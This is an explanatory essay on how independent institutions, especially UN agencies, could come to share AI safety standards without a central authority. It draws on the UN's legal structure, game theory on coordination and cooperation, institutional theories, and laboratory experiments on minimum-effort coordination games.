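# How Independent Institutions Come to Adopt Common AI Safety Standards Without a Central Authority

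## Autonomous institutions and the problem of common AI safety standards

In September 2022 the heads of the organisations in the United Nations (UN) system endorsed common principles for their own use of artificial intelligence (AI) through the Chief Executives Board (CEB), the forum in which they meet. The CEB's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draw on an earlier recommendation by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The endorsement left each organisation to change its own staff rules, contracts and software. The CEB's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) still recommended that UN organisations put in place or update internal policies on AI.

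Many institutions that govern or use AI are autonomous, meaning that each has its own mandate, governing body and budget, and no other organisation can command it. UN agencies are autonomous in this sense, as are national AI safety institutes and AI companies in their dealings with one another. A common standard is a rule, test or procedure that several such bodies agree to apply in the same way. Suppose two aid agencies work in the same refugee camp and exchange data about the same families. If one agency screens applicants with an AI system that the other tested and rejected as unreliable, the second agency's caution does not protect those families. A common standard would address this problem, but neither agency can order the other to adopt one, so it has to come about in some other way.

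### What makes a body autonomous

Much of the UN is legally a group of separate organisations rather than departments of a single one. Together they took in $62.9 billion and employed 120,635 people in 2025, according to CEB figures. The most independent are the specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Labour Organization (ILO). Governments created each of these by a separate treaty, in some cases before the UN existed.

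Article 57 of the UN Charter provides for these agencies to be brought into relationship with the UN but does not place them under UN control. Article 63 allows the Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 elected states, to negotiate an agreement with each agency, subject to the General Assembly's approval. The Council may then coordinate the agencies "through consultation with and recommendations to such agencies". Under Article 64, it may also arrange for them to report on what they have done about its recommendations. If an agency has done nothing, the Council can send its observations to the General Assembly.

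The United Nations legal repertory, a record of how UN organs have applied the Charter, contains a reminder that the General Assembly is the system's highest authority on coordination and policy. But the Assembly coordinates the specialised agencies through recommendations, the term used in Article 58 of the UN Charter. Article 103 gives states' Charter obligations priority over their obligations under other treaties, but a recommendation ordinarily creates no obligation to which that priority could apply. The Assembly has more control over funds and programmes such as UNICEF because it created them, though executive boards of member states supervise their work.

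CEB's *The Constitutional Background* reproduces clauses from the UN's agreement with the ILO, and most of the other agencies' agreements are similar. The UN and the ILO agreed to develop common personnel standards, partly to avoid competing for recruits. They also agreed to consult on whether the ILO's budget should become part of a general UN budget, but the agencies still have separate budgets. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund agreed to less. They undertook to consult the UN "from time to time" on administrative matters and stayed outside the common system of employment conditions. The drafters of these agreements did not have AI in mind, so a common AI standard could at best be based on a general clause about shared technical services, which also commits the parties only to consult.

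The CEB, whose predecessor dates from 1946, handles day-to-day coordination at the top. According to its *FAQ*, the Board now has 31 members: the UN itself, 12 funds and programmes, 15 specialised agencies and 3 related organisations. Their heads meet twice a year, supported by two committees of senior officials, one for programmes and one for management. CEB describes the UN system as a decentralised group of specialised bodies, "each with its own constitution, mandate, governing bodies and budgets". The Secretary-General chairs the Board but cannot instruct the head of the WHO, for example, who answers to that organisation's member states. The *Annual overview report of the United Nations System Chief Executives Board* (2026) calls the Board a coordinating body and presents its programme of joint savings as resting on "voluntary, coalition-based participation", even though the Board expected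 the system's revenue to fall by 20 per cent between 2024 and 2026.

Some member states want UN organisations to keep their autonomy. On 21 May 2025 the UN Committee for Programme and Coordination, a group of states that reviews coordination across the system, discussed the CEB's work. Its *Draft report* (2025) records that one delegation favoured stronger coordination but stressed that nobody should impose system-wide approaches on UN organisations "without the consent of their respective governing bodies". The Committee made no ruling on this point. In the same debate a delegation complained of redundancy among more than 700 AI initiatives across the system. Governments can sincerely want both less duplication and a veto for every governing body, but the vetoes make duplication harder to reduce.

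The consent requirement applies even to routine business. The Joint Inspection Unit is the UN system's external oversight body, but Capello, Hermie and Chowdhury (2026) write that its authority does not lie "in issuing binding instructions". In 2026 the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, asked its Council to decide whether to accept several of the Unit's system-wide recommendations. Governing bodies and executive heads sometimes decline. The Joint Inspection Unit (2026) reported that organisations had accepted 78.8 per cent of the recommendations it issued between 2017 and 2024, while the International Atomic Energy Agency had accepted 43.7 per cent.

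Largely the same governments sit on all these governing bodies, but this overlap does not necessarily solve the problem. A government tends to send its health ministry to the WHO and its telecommunications ministry to the ITU, and the two ministries may have different views on AI or may never have discussed it with each other.

Donors can also influence an organisation's standards through the conditions they attach to funding. Core funding is money an organisation may spend as its governing body decides, while earmarked funding is tied by the donor to a project, theme or country, such as vaccination in one province. A donor can write an audit or a reporting duty into the agreement for an earmarked grant, and so introduce a practice that no governing body voted for. The Joint Inspection Unit found that donors' reporting and oversight conditions had intensified since it first flagged them in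 2017, and that governing bodies had limited visibility of what their executive heads were agreeing to. Donors could require AI safety tests in the same way, but each donor could require a different test.

### What an AI safety standard can be

The phrase "AI safety standard" covers some quite different obligations, and they are not equally hard to share.

The most familiar safety standard is a test before deployment, in which an organisation examines an AI system for dangerous or unreliable behaviour. To share this standard, several bodies must agree on what to test for, how to run the test and what result counts as a pass. What they must agree on also keeps changing. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of the technology, found that reliable testing before deployment has become harder to conduct, according to the knowledge-management magazine RealKM (2026).

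A standard for reporting incidents is technically simpler. An institution that adopts it promises to tell others when an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. Participants need a shared definition of an incident and somewhere to send reports, but they may not want to file reports that make them look bad to donors and rivals.

A risk threshold is a level of danger at which an organisation must stop or add safeguards. The UN system has so far agreed only on a method for setting such limits. In 2025 the CEB's management committee endorsed updated guidelines on risk appetite statements, in which an organisation declares how much risk it will take to pursue its objectives. CEB says the guidelines help each organisation identify and ratify its own appetite, so two agencies could follow them faithfully and still set very different limits.

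Rules on human oversight, which set out which decisions a person must make or approve, can conflict with an organisation's purpose. In its AI strategy for 2025 to 2027, the World Food Programme (WFP, 2025) aims to use AI to accelerate its frontline response. A common rule that a person must approve every AI-assisted allocation of food would slow that response in an emergency, when speed is much of what the WFP exists to provide. This is one form of mandate clash, in which a common rule conflicts with a body's assigned task. In the other form, two bodies hold authority over the same matter.

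An institution can set any of these standards for itself or for others. UNESCO addressed its recommendation on AI ethics to governments, whereas the 2022 principles that draw on it concern UN organisations' own use of AI. In the 2024 white paper, CEB advises UN organisations to present their instruments to member states as a combined toolbox and, separately, to write internal policies.

Internal and outward standards require agreement from different people. An agency's head and governing body can adopt a standard for internal use and enforce it through staff rules and purchasing. An outward standard depends on states or companies, which may change nothing even after an agency formally adopts it. Success with internal rules is therefore weak evidence that the same institutions could get governments or AI developers to follow a standard. The two are somewhat connected, since an agency that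 urges governments to test AI before deployment is open to criticism if it does not test its own AI systems before using them.

### Four degrees of adoption

Organisations use "adopted" for anything from announcing a standard in a press release to following it under audit. It helps to separate four degrees of adoption: endorsing a standard, writing it into the organisation's own rules, following it in practice, and having that practice independently checked.

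A body endorses a standard when its leaders publicly approve it. WFP welcomed the UN principles on 21 September 2022, the same month the CEB endorsed them (WFP, 2022). Endorsement can come this quickly because it requires so little. It may still be useful, since staff who want a rule can cite it.

The second degree is a change to the body's own rules, whether in a staff policy, a contract template or a legal commitment. In an example from outside AI, the Council of the International Organization for Migration accepted the statute of the Joint Inspection Unit, and the organisation will be subject to the Unit's inspections from 1 January 2027. A strategy that announces aims but does not require staff to do anything specific falls short of this degree.

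Practice is what staff do, so the share of staff using a system is better evidence of practice than the number of organisations that have joined it. The UN Digital ID, a shared system for verifying staff records, grew from 6 to 12 participating organisations in 2025. CEB reports that the six founding organisations also set goals for the share of their staff who would be using it by June 2026.

Organisations do not always carry out the recommendations they accept, and the Joint Inspection Unit's records give a rough idea of the gap. Organisations had implemented 81.2 per cent of the recommendations they accepted from the 2017 to 2024 reports, or 64 per cent of all those issued. The ITU's acceptance rate was not below average, yet it had implemented only 40.3 per cent of what it accepted. Some of the shortfall arises because newer recommendations have had less time to be implemented. The overall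 implementation rate was 73.2 per cent for recommendations from 2017 and 30.1 per cent for those from 2024. More encouragingly, organisations had implemented 88.2 per cent of the accepted recommendations that aimed at better coordination, one of the highest rates for any category. However, these are inspectors' proposals on management, not safety standards, and the organisations recorded their own progress, so the figures are probably generous.

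The remaining option is independent checking, in which someone who does not answer to the people doing the work verifies that they do it. WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026) records 27 internal audits issued in 2025. Four concerned information technology, and the one on network security concluded that the agency needed major improvement. None of the four had AI in its title. After budget cuts, the Inspector General's office estimated that it would now audit high-risk parts of the organisation about every 3.1 years and low-risk parts every 13.7. Those intervals may be tolerable for a warehouse, but an agency could adopt an AI model and replace it several times between audits. The Inspector General is also only partly independent, reporting to the agency's Executive Board every year but working from an audit plan that the Executive Director approves.

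The degrees need not occur in order. A careful engineering team may test every model without a rule requiring it, and the testing may stop when the team is gone. A body can also write a rule and arrange an audit before anyone has changed their habits, and the audit will then show that they haven't.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory comes first because it predicts when separate institutions gain from a common rule and when each does better to wait for the others. Part of it concerns regime complexes, which are sets of overlapping institutions on one subject with no hierarchy among them. Laboratory experiments can test these predictions by changing one condition at a time, for instance by letting some groups vote on a rule and giving it to others without a vote. However, a volunteer playing for small sums is very different from an agency with a board and donors.

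Evaluations of UN reforms come closer to the real setting. They can show what happened when governments asked a resident coordinator, the official who leads the UN organisations in one country, to align bodies that the coordinator did not command. Funding data and surveys of officials can show whether cooperation is associated with particular kinds of funding. They are less useful for separating cause from effect, because organisations that already cooperate may attract the funding that rewards cooperation.

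Case studies of lead agencies, where one body among equals coordinates the others on a subject, can show how that coordination works from the inside and where it fails. Histories of common standards in other fields can establish who moved first and under what pressure, but historians are more likely to write about standards that survived than about those that were forgotten. Studies of proposed international AI institutions can set out the arguments for and against a central body, but most of the designs have no outcomes to observe yet. The most direct evidence is the record of AI bodies themselves, including UN organisations' own AI rules and the joint tests that national institutes run with one another and with companies. That record is short, since the UN system's working group on AI dates only from 2020.

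## What theory predicts about adoption without a central authority

Institutions can lack a common AI safety standard for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not work for another. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to distinguish these reasons. The institutions may all want a common standard but disagree about whose to adopt. Each may be willing to adopt one only if enough others do. Or each may lose more than it gains by adopting one, because most of the benefit goes to others.

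Different obstacles to adoption can look identical from the outside. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with ice hockey players who still went without helmets after one of them suffered a serious head injury. *Newsweek* had reported that many players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, while others feared ridicule. A player slowed down by a helmet may do better without one whatever the others wear, but a player deterred only by ridicule will wear one once enough others do. A league can solve either problem by making helmets compulsory, but independent institutions have no central authority that can impose a standard on them.

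### Choosing between rival standards

Suppose two agencies each have their own form for reporting AI incidents, and they can exchange reports only if both use the same one. A shared form is worth 2 a year to each agency, plus 1 to the agency whose form they choose, since it does not have to retrain its staff. If they use different forms, both get 0. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes. It has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone, and each agency prefers the one in which both use its own form.

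The political scientist Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, called such cases dilemmas of common aversions, because the parties agree mainly on what they want to avoid. Reaching agreement gets harder as their preferences diverge. But once they have agreed, the arrangement is self-enforcing, since a party that departs from it immediately hurts itself. A party that does leave will do so openly, because it wants to push the others towards a different standard.

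This still leaves the question of who gets their way. In *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), Stein compares two rules for cars that meet at a junction. One rule lets Cadillacs go before Volkswagens, so the same drivers always win, and Stein calls this "coordination for the powerful". The other gives priority to whoever comes from the right, so different drivers go first at different times. Agencies could similarly all take the largest agency's form, or they could use the health agency's definitions for medical AI and the labour agency's for hiring systems.

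In a 1991 article on global communications, Stephen Krasner argued that problems of this kind are more common in world politics than problems of cheating, as Fearon (1998) recounts in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Krasner thought that relative power usually decides them. If he is right, the AI standard most likely to spread is the one the strongest body already uses, whether or not it is the safest.

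One kind of problem can also turn into another. Stein's example is the radio spectrum, where countries claimed free frequencies and registered them with an international board. This worked while frequencies were plentiful. As the band filled up, some newer states came to prefer interference to having no frequency at all, hoping that the other broadcaster would eventually give up. They no longer shared the aversion to interference that had sustained the arrangement. An agency that had no part in drafting an AI standard might similarly prefer incompatible standards to a common one that doesn't meet its needs.

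### Adopting only if enough others do

Now suppose that ten agencies can each adopt an incident-reporting standard. Adopting it lowers an agency's payoff by 4, and each other adopter raises that payoff by 1 by sending the agency reports it can learn from. An agency's payoff is therefore k − 4 if it adopts alongside k others, and 0 if it stays out.

If no agency has adopted the standard, the first to adopt it alone would get −4, so none does. If all ten have adopted it, each gets 9 − 4 = 5 and would get 0 if it left, so all stay. This is an assurance game, in which both outcomes are stable but every agency prefers the one where all adopt.

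Five adopters are enough to shift the group from no adoption to full adoption. Each of the remaining five would then get 5 − 4 = 1 by joining, and more as others did too. The first five break even until the others join, and end up with 5 each. Four adopters are not quite enough, because a fifth agency would get exactly 0 whether or not it joined. *Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) analyses an equivalent game, in which players receive 4 for staying out and 1 per other adopter for joining. "Tipping set" is its term for a group whose move makes everyone else follow.

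An agency that adopts first loses 4 until others join, but five agencies that adopt on the same day lose nothing. A donor could make adoption safe for five agencies by promising to raise their payoffs slightly above zero if too few others join. The rest then follow, and the donor never has to pay. The agencies have to believe the promise, so the donor needs to have the money available.

Stein thought that this kind of problem hardly needed an institution, because parties who know each other's preferences will converge on the outcome they all prefer. At most, he argued, they need something like an extradition treaty to assure them of what others will do. That seems too optimistic for ten agencies. One agency may know that another would like to adopt a standard without knowing whether that agency expects the other eight to adopt it. Stein himself noted that parties who guard against their worst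 outcome can get stuck at the bad equilibrium. Many public bodies behave roughly this way.

Real agencies also differ in how much they have to lose. In another of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, the payoff for staying out is 0.91 for the first player, 1.82 for the second, and so on up to 9.1 for the tenth. If only the first player adopts, nobody follows, because even the second would get only 1 by joining. If the tenth player adopts, the first follows because 1 is more than 0.91, then the second because 2 is more than 1.82, and so on until all ten have adopted. The most willing agency is therefore a poor choice to go first, because it would have joined early anyway.

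But the reluctant player may not stay. Heal and Kunreuther treat adoption by all ten as an equilibrium here, but by their numbers the tenth player gets 9 by staying and 9.1 by leaving. If it leaves, the ninth also does better by leaving (8.19 against 8), and the rest leave in turn. Whoever recruits a large, reluctant agency may have to keep paying it.

Early adopters can also make adoption cheaper for those who come later. Heal and Kunreuther give the example of unleaded petrol. American companies first bore the fixed costs of redesigning engines and refineries. Germany switched before Italy did, and filling stations in parts of Italy began selling unleaded fuel to German tourists before the law required it. An agency that writes a good AI test and gives it away could similarly lower the costs for later adopters.

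### Paying for benefits that go to others

If the only change to the ten-agency example is that adopters publish their incident reports, an agency that stays out learns as much as one that joins. With k other adopters, a non-adopter gets k and an adopter still gets k − 4. Adopting therefore lowers an agency's payoff by 4 whatever the others do, so no agency adopts. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, because each adoption would give the other nine agencies 1 apiece, a total gain of 9 against the adopter's loss of 4.

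| Total adopters | Each adopter gets | Each non-adopter gets, if only adopters see reports | Each non-adopter gets, if everyone sees reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 5 | – | – |

The remedies for the assurance game fail here. An agency that is certain the other nine will adopt does best by staying out, since it gets 9 that way and 5 by joining. If a donor secures five adopters, the remaining agencies benefit from their reports without adopting. To make adoption worthwhile for every agency, the donor would have to pay each of them slightly more than 4, or just over 40 in total. That would still be a good use of money, because ten adoptions produce benefits of 90, but the donor would have to pay even if the plan worked, unlike with a promise that costs nothing if it succeeds.

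A smaller coalition can sometimes form without a donor. Schelling asked how many players must cooperate before they are better off than if nobody had, even while others free-ride. In this example the answer is six, with each member getting 1 and each of the four outsiders getting 6. The six could sign an agreement that takes effect only with six signatures and lapses if anyone leaves. The sixth agency would then get 1 by signing and 0 by refusing, so it would sign. But every agency would rather be an outsider, and the payoffs do not determine which four will be. The agencies' combined payoff would be 30, compared with 50 if all ten adopted.

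Whether a partial coalition is useful depends on the standard. Schelling contrasts a lighthouse, which needs only enough contributors to spread the cost, with limits on whaling, where enough unrestrained whalers can make everyone else's restraint pointless. Incident reporting is more like the lighthouse, since six agencies' reports are useful even if four other agencies file none. A risk threshold for developing dangerous AI systems may be more like the whaling limit. If one developer outside the agreement can cause the harm, which developers stay out matters more than how many join.

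Cheating also becomes a problem. Stein argued that a prisoner's dilemma requires formal arrangements that define cheating and let each party spot it quickly, as in arms control treaties or the International Coffee Agreement. An agency could adopt the reporting standard on paper but avoid most of the cost by reporting very few incidents. Independent checking is therefore much more valuable in a prisoner's dilemma than in a dispute over whose form to use.

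Publishing reports improves safety but removes the reason to join. If the adopters shared their reports only with members, they would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into the assurance game, in which wider adoption is more likely. But they would also be withholding warnings about dangerous AI systems from agencies that serve the same people. They might instead publish urgent warnings and reserve the detailed data for contributors, although the warnings may be most of what outsiders want.

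Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticised the habit of treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. He showed that coordination problems have different implications for how formal and stable institutions need to be, and for what a dominant state contributes. With AI standards, agencies would waste money on inspectors if they only need to agree on a form, and a meeting to exchange assurances would be useless if each agency gains by staying out.

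### Bargaining first, enforcement later

Fearon objected to classifying problems this way. He argued that there are nearly always many ways to write an agreement and that the parties rank them differently. In his view, the same negotiation is first a battle of the sexes, in which the parties bargain over which version to adopt, and then a prisoner's dilemma, in which they must find a way to enforce it.

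Earlier theorists had held that cooperation is easier when parties expect to deal with one another for a long time, since each can punish cheating later. Fearon accepted that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce, but argued that it can also delay them. It raises the value of getting favourable terms, so the parties may bargain for longer.

Suppose the two agencies with rival forms need a standard for T years. An agency that accepts the other's form now gets 2T. If it holds out for one year and the other then gives way, it gets nothing in the first year and 3 in each later year, or 3(T − 1). Holding out gives the higher total if T is more than 3. Over two years the agency does better to concede, getting 4 instead of 3, while over ten years it could get 27 by holding out instead of 20. But the other agency can do the same calculation, and both may then hold out for years. Snidal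 had raised the possibility that a long horizon would make states care more about who gains, but he expected the stability of coordination to outweigh this effect.

Fearon seems right that agreement comes before enforcement. In incident reporting, for example, agencies must settle on a definition and a database before they can check whether others are filing honestly. His argument also suggests that a standard expiring after, say, two years would be easier to agree on but harder to enforce. That may be a reasonable trade-off for AI, since agencies would probably have to rewrite their tests within a few years anyway.

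### Why agencies protect their mandates

The examples so far treat each agency as a single decision-maker with a fixed cost of adoption. Principal-agent theory helps explain where that cost comes from. In this theory, a principal gives a task to an agent whose actions it cannot fully observe or control. In *The governor's dilemma*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues describe a trade-off between competence and control. Competent agents are hard to control because the principal needs what they contribute, and tight control prevents agents from developing or using their abilities. A government that wants an expert health agency must therefore accept one that can resist it, including when it asks the agency to follow someone else's AI rules.

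A governing body tends to judge its agency by the task it assigned. The board of a food agency will notice late deliveries but is less likely to notice an accident that a common AI rule prevented at another agency. Suppose a rule requiring human approval raises the food agency's cost of adoption from 4 to 10, while the cost for the other nine agencies stays at 4. Even if all nine adopt the rule, the food agency would have a net loss of 1 by joining, so it stays out. An exemption for emergencies might reduce its cost to 6, and it would then join if at least seven others had. But with enough exemptions, the agencies no longer have a common standard.

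Each UN agency also has many principals, the governments that supervise it, and they may want incompatible things from it. This gives the agency's managers some freedom to follow the governments they agree with. Any one government would also struggle to offer a trade in which two agencies each give something up, because it would need the consent of other governments on both boards.

Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in 1978, puts more weight on money. An organisation tends to yield to whoever controls resources it cannot easily get elsewhere. The theory helps explain why agencies clash over whose mandate covers a subject. A mandate for AI brings staff, attention and donors, so an agency that concedes the subject to another may also lose income. Both agencies might prefer one standard to two, but each has a financial reason to want to host it.

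The two theories imply different remedies. If agencies resist because of how their boards judge them, a board could remove the resistance by adding safety to the agency's mandate. If they resist because of money, changing the mandate will do little unless the funding also changes. Under either theory, agencies may resist in good faith. The managers of a food agency, for example, may believe that following a rule somebody else wrote would hurt the hungry people they serve.

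### How order could arise anyway

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the idea of a regime complex in 2004, in a study of the overlapping institutions that govern plant genetic resources. Alter and Raustiala (2018) identify the lack of hierarchy among the institutions as the central feature. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) apply the same description to AI in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

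The concept describes a setting and does not predict whether a common standard will emerge in it. Overlapping institutions allow governments and companies to go to whichever has the most convenient rules, which should make a strict standard harder to spread. But Robert Keohane and Victor argued in 2011 that a loose set of institutions on climate change could be more flexible and adaptable than a single comprehensive regime. States can also reorganize a complex after it has formed. *Ordering global governance complexes*, a study of civil aviation, examines how they merge or dissolve institutions or change their mandates. Agencies cannot do this to one another, so they need another way to arrive at a common standard.

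One possibility is orchestration, which Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2016), in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, define as enlisting voluntary intermediaries to pursue a shared goal. The orchestrator cannot control them by contract, so it depends on their being like-minded. The chair of the CEB, for example, could bring five willing agencies together, give them a template and let them announce their adoption on the same day. This would be enough to get the rest to adopt in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where even agencies that share the goal do better when others do the work. Orchestration is therefore likely to start well and then stall when it runs out of sympathetic agencies.

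Another route is deference, in which one institution accepts another's authority to make the rules on a subject. In 2005 the UN Security Council urged all states to implement the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, a separate anti-money-laundering body. In *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes*, Pratt (2018) studied more than 2,000 policy documents from organisations concerned with counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. Organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to focus their rule-making on separate parts of an issue. Organisations with weaker member states tended to defer to those with more powerful members.

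Pratt's study is good evidence that institutions can settle questions of authority without a superior. It is weaker evidence that deference causes the division of labour, since organisations that already work on different subissues give up little by deferring. Deference can pool expertise, but the finding about power is a warning for AI safety, because a body with powerful members does not necessarily know the most about testing AI systems.

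Gehring and Faude (2014), in *A theory of emerging order within institutional complexes*, start from competition instead. Governments that belong to several overlapping institutions may fight over a particular rule, but they share an interest in some kind of order among those institutions. Gehring and Faude call this a setting of nested games and argue that competition leads the institutions to adapt and specialise. This may work less well when the ministries that represent a government in different institutions rarely talk to each other. Specialisation also doesn't guarantee a common standard. A health agency and a labour agency could divide AI between them and still test the same model in incompatible ways.

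The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explained in 1983 why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another. Some yield to pressure from those they depend on, and some hire professionals who learned the same methods. Others are uncertain what to do and copy an organisation that seems successful. Copying could spread an AI standard quickly, whether the standard is good or bad, because few agencies are sure what good AI testing looks like. John Meyer and Brian Rowan had argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures to appear legitimate while keeping them separate from daily work. If agencies treated an AI standard this way, many would endorse it or write it into their rules, but few would practise it.

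*Hierarchy in Complexity*, a draft paper by Elsig, Kim and colleagues (2025), tests whether past adoption makes further adoption more likely. It examines references to intellectual property treaties in trade agreements signed since 1985, grading each from 1, for acknowledging an obligation, to 3, for a commitment to join the treaty. References were few and scattered in 1995, but by 2005 they clustered around the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, and several older conventions. The more existing trade agreements referred to a treaty, the more likely later ones were to do so. Treaties and declarations that rivalled or softened TRIPS also gained references but did not become central.

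This clustering is what one would expect if each adoption makes the next more attractive, but it could have other causes. TRIPS itself refers to the older conventions, and powerful governments with strong intellectual property industries wanted TRIPS in their trade agreements. The statistical model partly controls for country characteristics, but it is difficult to separate the effect of earlier adoptions from that of years of steady pressure by the same governments. The study also measures what negotiators wrote into agreements, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their practice.

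### Can these theories be wrong?

There are so many theories that one of them will fit almost any outcome. Researchers can attribute adoption to agencies' confidence that others would adopt too, and explain a failure to adopt as a prisoner's dilemma. Fearon similarly complained that game theory gives little guidance on how the parties rank the outcomes, so most of the explanation comes from the preferences researchers assign to them.

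This is a fair criticism of after-the-fact explanations. It has less force if researchers commit to predictions in advance, because the theories disagree about who will adopt first and what will stop adoption. The following predictions are partly inferences from the theories, and some need more detail before anyone can test them.

| Explanation | Who adopts first | What makes adoption stop |
|---|---|---|
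| Rival standards | The body whose own version is on offer, often the most powerful | Each side holds out for its own version |
| Assurance | A group large enough to break even together | Too few agencies trust that others will join |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Agencies that someone pays, or a coalition that can bind itself | Outsiders get the benefits free, or members cheat unseen |
| Principal-agent theory | Agencies whose assigned task the rule helps | The rule slows the work on which boards judge an agency |
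| Resource dependence | Agencies that rely most on a donor who wants the standard | The donor leaves, or donors demand different standards |
| Orchestration | Agencies that already share the orchestrator's goal | The orchestrator runs out of like-minded agencies |
| Deference | Bodies with weaker members, following bodies with stronger ones | Two bodies of similar standing claim the same subissue |
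| Division of labour | The specialist body on each subissue | Bodies settle into separate areas and stop aligning their rules |
| Imitation | Prestigious bodies, then those least sure what to do | The model organisation loses its prestige |

Some observations would distinguish the theories fairly clearly. If five agencies credibly commit themselves and the others quickly follow, the problem was probably assurance. If the others welcome the news but still stay out, the situation looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. How an agency leaves is also evidence, since one that wants a different standard would likely complain publicly, while one that is saving money would likely file fewer reports without saying so.

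Assurance and imitation are harder to separate because both predict a slow start followed by a rush, so adoption dates would not distinguish them. What late adopters do after joining would be more useful evidence. Agencies that joined because other agencies' reports had become valuable should read and use those reports, while agencies that joined because a respected organisation had done so may never read them.

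## Laboratory experiments on coordination and joint rules

In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs, so they know which game the players are in. They can then test whether people who would all gain from a common rule adopt it, and what helps when they don't. Most players are students earning a few dollars or euros.

### One low choice can spoil the result

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) studies a game in which the lowest choice in a group limits what everyone can earn. Each player privately picks a whole number from 1 to 7, representing effort, and earns 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest number anyone picked, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own number. Each player earns $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and $0.70 if everyone picks 1, but a player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns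 only $0.10.

Any outcome in which all players pick the same number is an equilibrium, and everyone prefers the one where all pick 7. This is a stricter assurance game than the incident-reporting example, where five adopters out of ten were enough, because a single low choice removes the benefit of everyone else's effort.

The players could not talk to one another. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the minimum was 1 in every period after the third. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the fifth-period results of this and several similar experiments:

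| Players in group | Number of groups | Groups with a minimum of 7 | Groups with a minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The payoffs help explain why group size matters so much. Suppose a player expects each of the others to pick either 7 or 1. Picking 7 is the better bet only if the chance that all the others pick 7 is above one half. With one partner, the player needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that the partner will pick 7, while in a group of 15 the player needs to be about 95 per cent confident in each of the other 14. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, likewise traced the pattern to players' uncertainty about one another.

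Some AI standards have this structure. If ten agencies pool data about the same families, one agency's unreliable screening tool can corrupt the records of all ten. Agency heads can talk to each other, but Weber notes that large groups struggle with this game even when they can communicate.

### Adding members one at a time

If pairs coordinate easily, a large group might succeed by starting as a pair. Weber tested this with groups of 12 students and payoffs 40 cents lower than in the original game. In five control sessions, all 12 played from the start, and the minimum fell to 1 every time. In 12 other sessions, two students began and the rest joined later, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everybody had seen. Newcomers knew the minimum in every earlier period in nine of these sessions, but in the other three they waited in another room without that information.

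Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers grew to 12 members with the minimum still at 7. In two others, the minimum held at 5 and 3 until the final periods, and in the remaining four it ended at 1. In all three groups with uninformed newcomers, the minimum had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. When Weber treated each group as a single observation, the differences were not significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the evidence is promising but comes from a small number of groups.

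In a companion experiment, Weber let a participant acting as manager decide when to add people. All four managers added people too quickly, and the minimum fell. Two started again, grew more slowly, and ended with 12-person groups at minimums of 6 and 7. In one session of the main experiment, players came to expect the minimum to fall by 1 whenever somebody joined, and several lowered their choices in advance. Agencies that weaken a standard each time they admit a member could likewise teach one another to expect the next weakening and lower their own standards in advance.

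Two agencies could copy the successful groups by practising an AI standard together and showing their records to each newcomer. But a pair in Weber's game earns the full benefit immediately, whereas two adopters in the incident-reporting example would each lose 3 until others joined. Slow growth therefore suits a standard that is worthwhile even when only two agencies have adopted it.

### A temporary bonus

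Growth does not help a group that is already large and stuck at low effort. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) tried paying such groups to coordinate. They put students in Barcelona and Cleveland into "firms" of four for 30 rounds. Each player chose between 0 and 40 hours of effort, in steps of ten, and received 200 points, minus 5 for each hour they chose, plus a bonus for each hour chosen by the firm's lowest-effort member.

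For the first ten rounds the bonus was 6. Going from 0 to 10 hours used up 50 of a player's points and earned 60 if the other three players did the same, so it was worth trying only for someone about 94 per cent sure that each of the others would. By round 10, the lowest number of hours chosen was 0 in 45 of the 58 firms.

The researchers then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 firms and left it at 6 in the other ten. At a bonus of 14, the necessary confidence drops to about 71 per cent (the working paper gives 76, but its payoffs imply 71). Of the 38 firms that had been stuck at 0 and received a higher bonus, 15 had all four players choosing 40 hours by round 20, while 11 were still at 0. The firms whose bonus stayed at 6 did not improve.

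Larger raises worked no better. Among firms stuck at zero effort, 7 of 24 reached full effort with a bonus of 14, compared with 8 of 14 that got smaller raises. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the raise mattered mainly as a signal to increase effort together. If so, a donor might get most of the effect for a modest sum, as long as every agency knows that the others are getting money too.

Brandts and Cooper also cut the bonus back to 6 in ten firms after round 20. Eight of these firms had raised their effort above 0. Over the next ten rounds, two of the eight stayed at full effort, two dipped and recovered, and four settled at a lower level. Brandts and Cooper correctly describe this as evidence that temporary incentives can have a permanent effect, although half of the improved firms did not keep all their gains.

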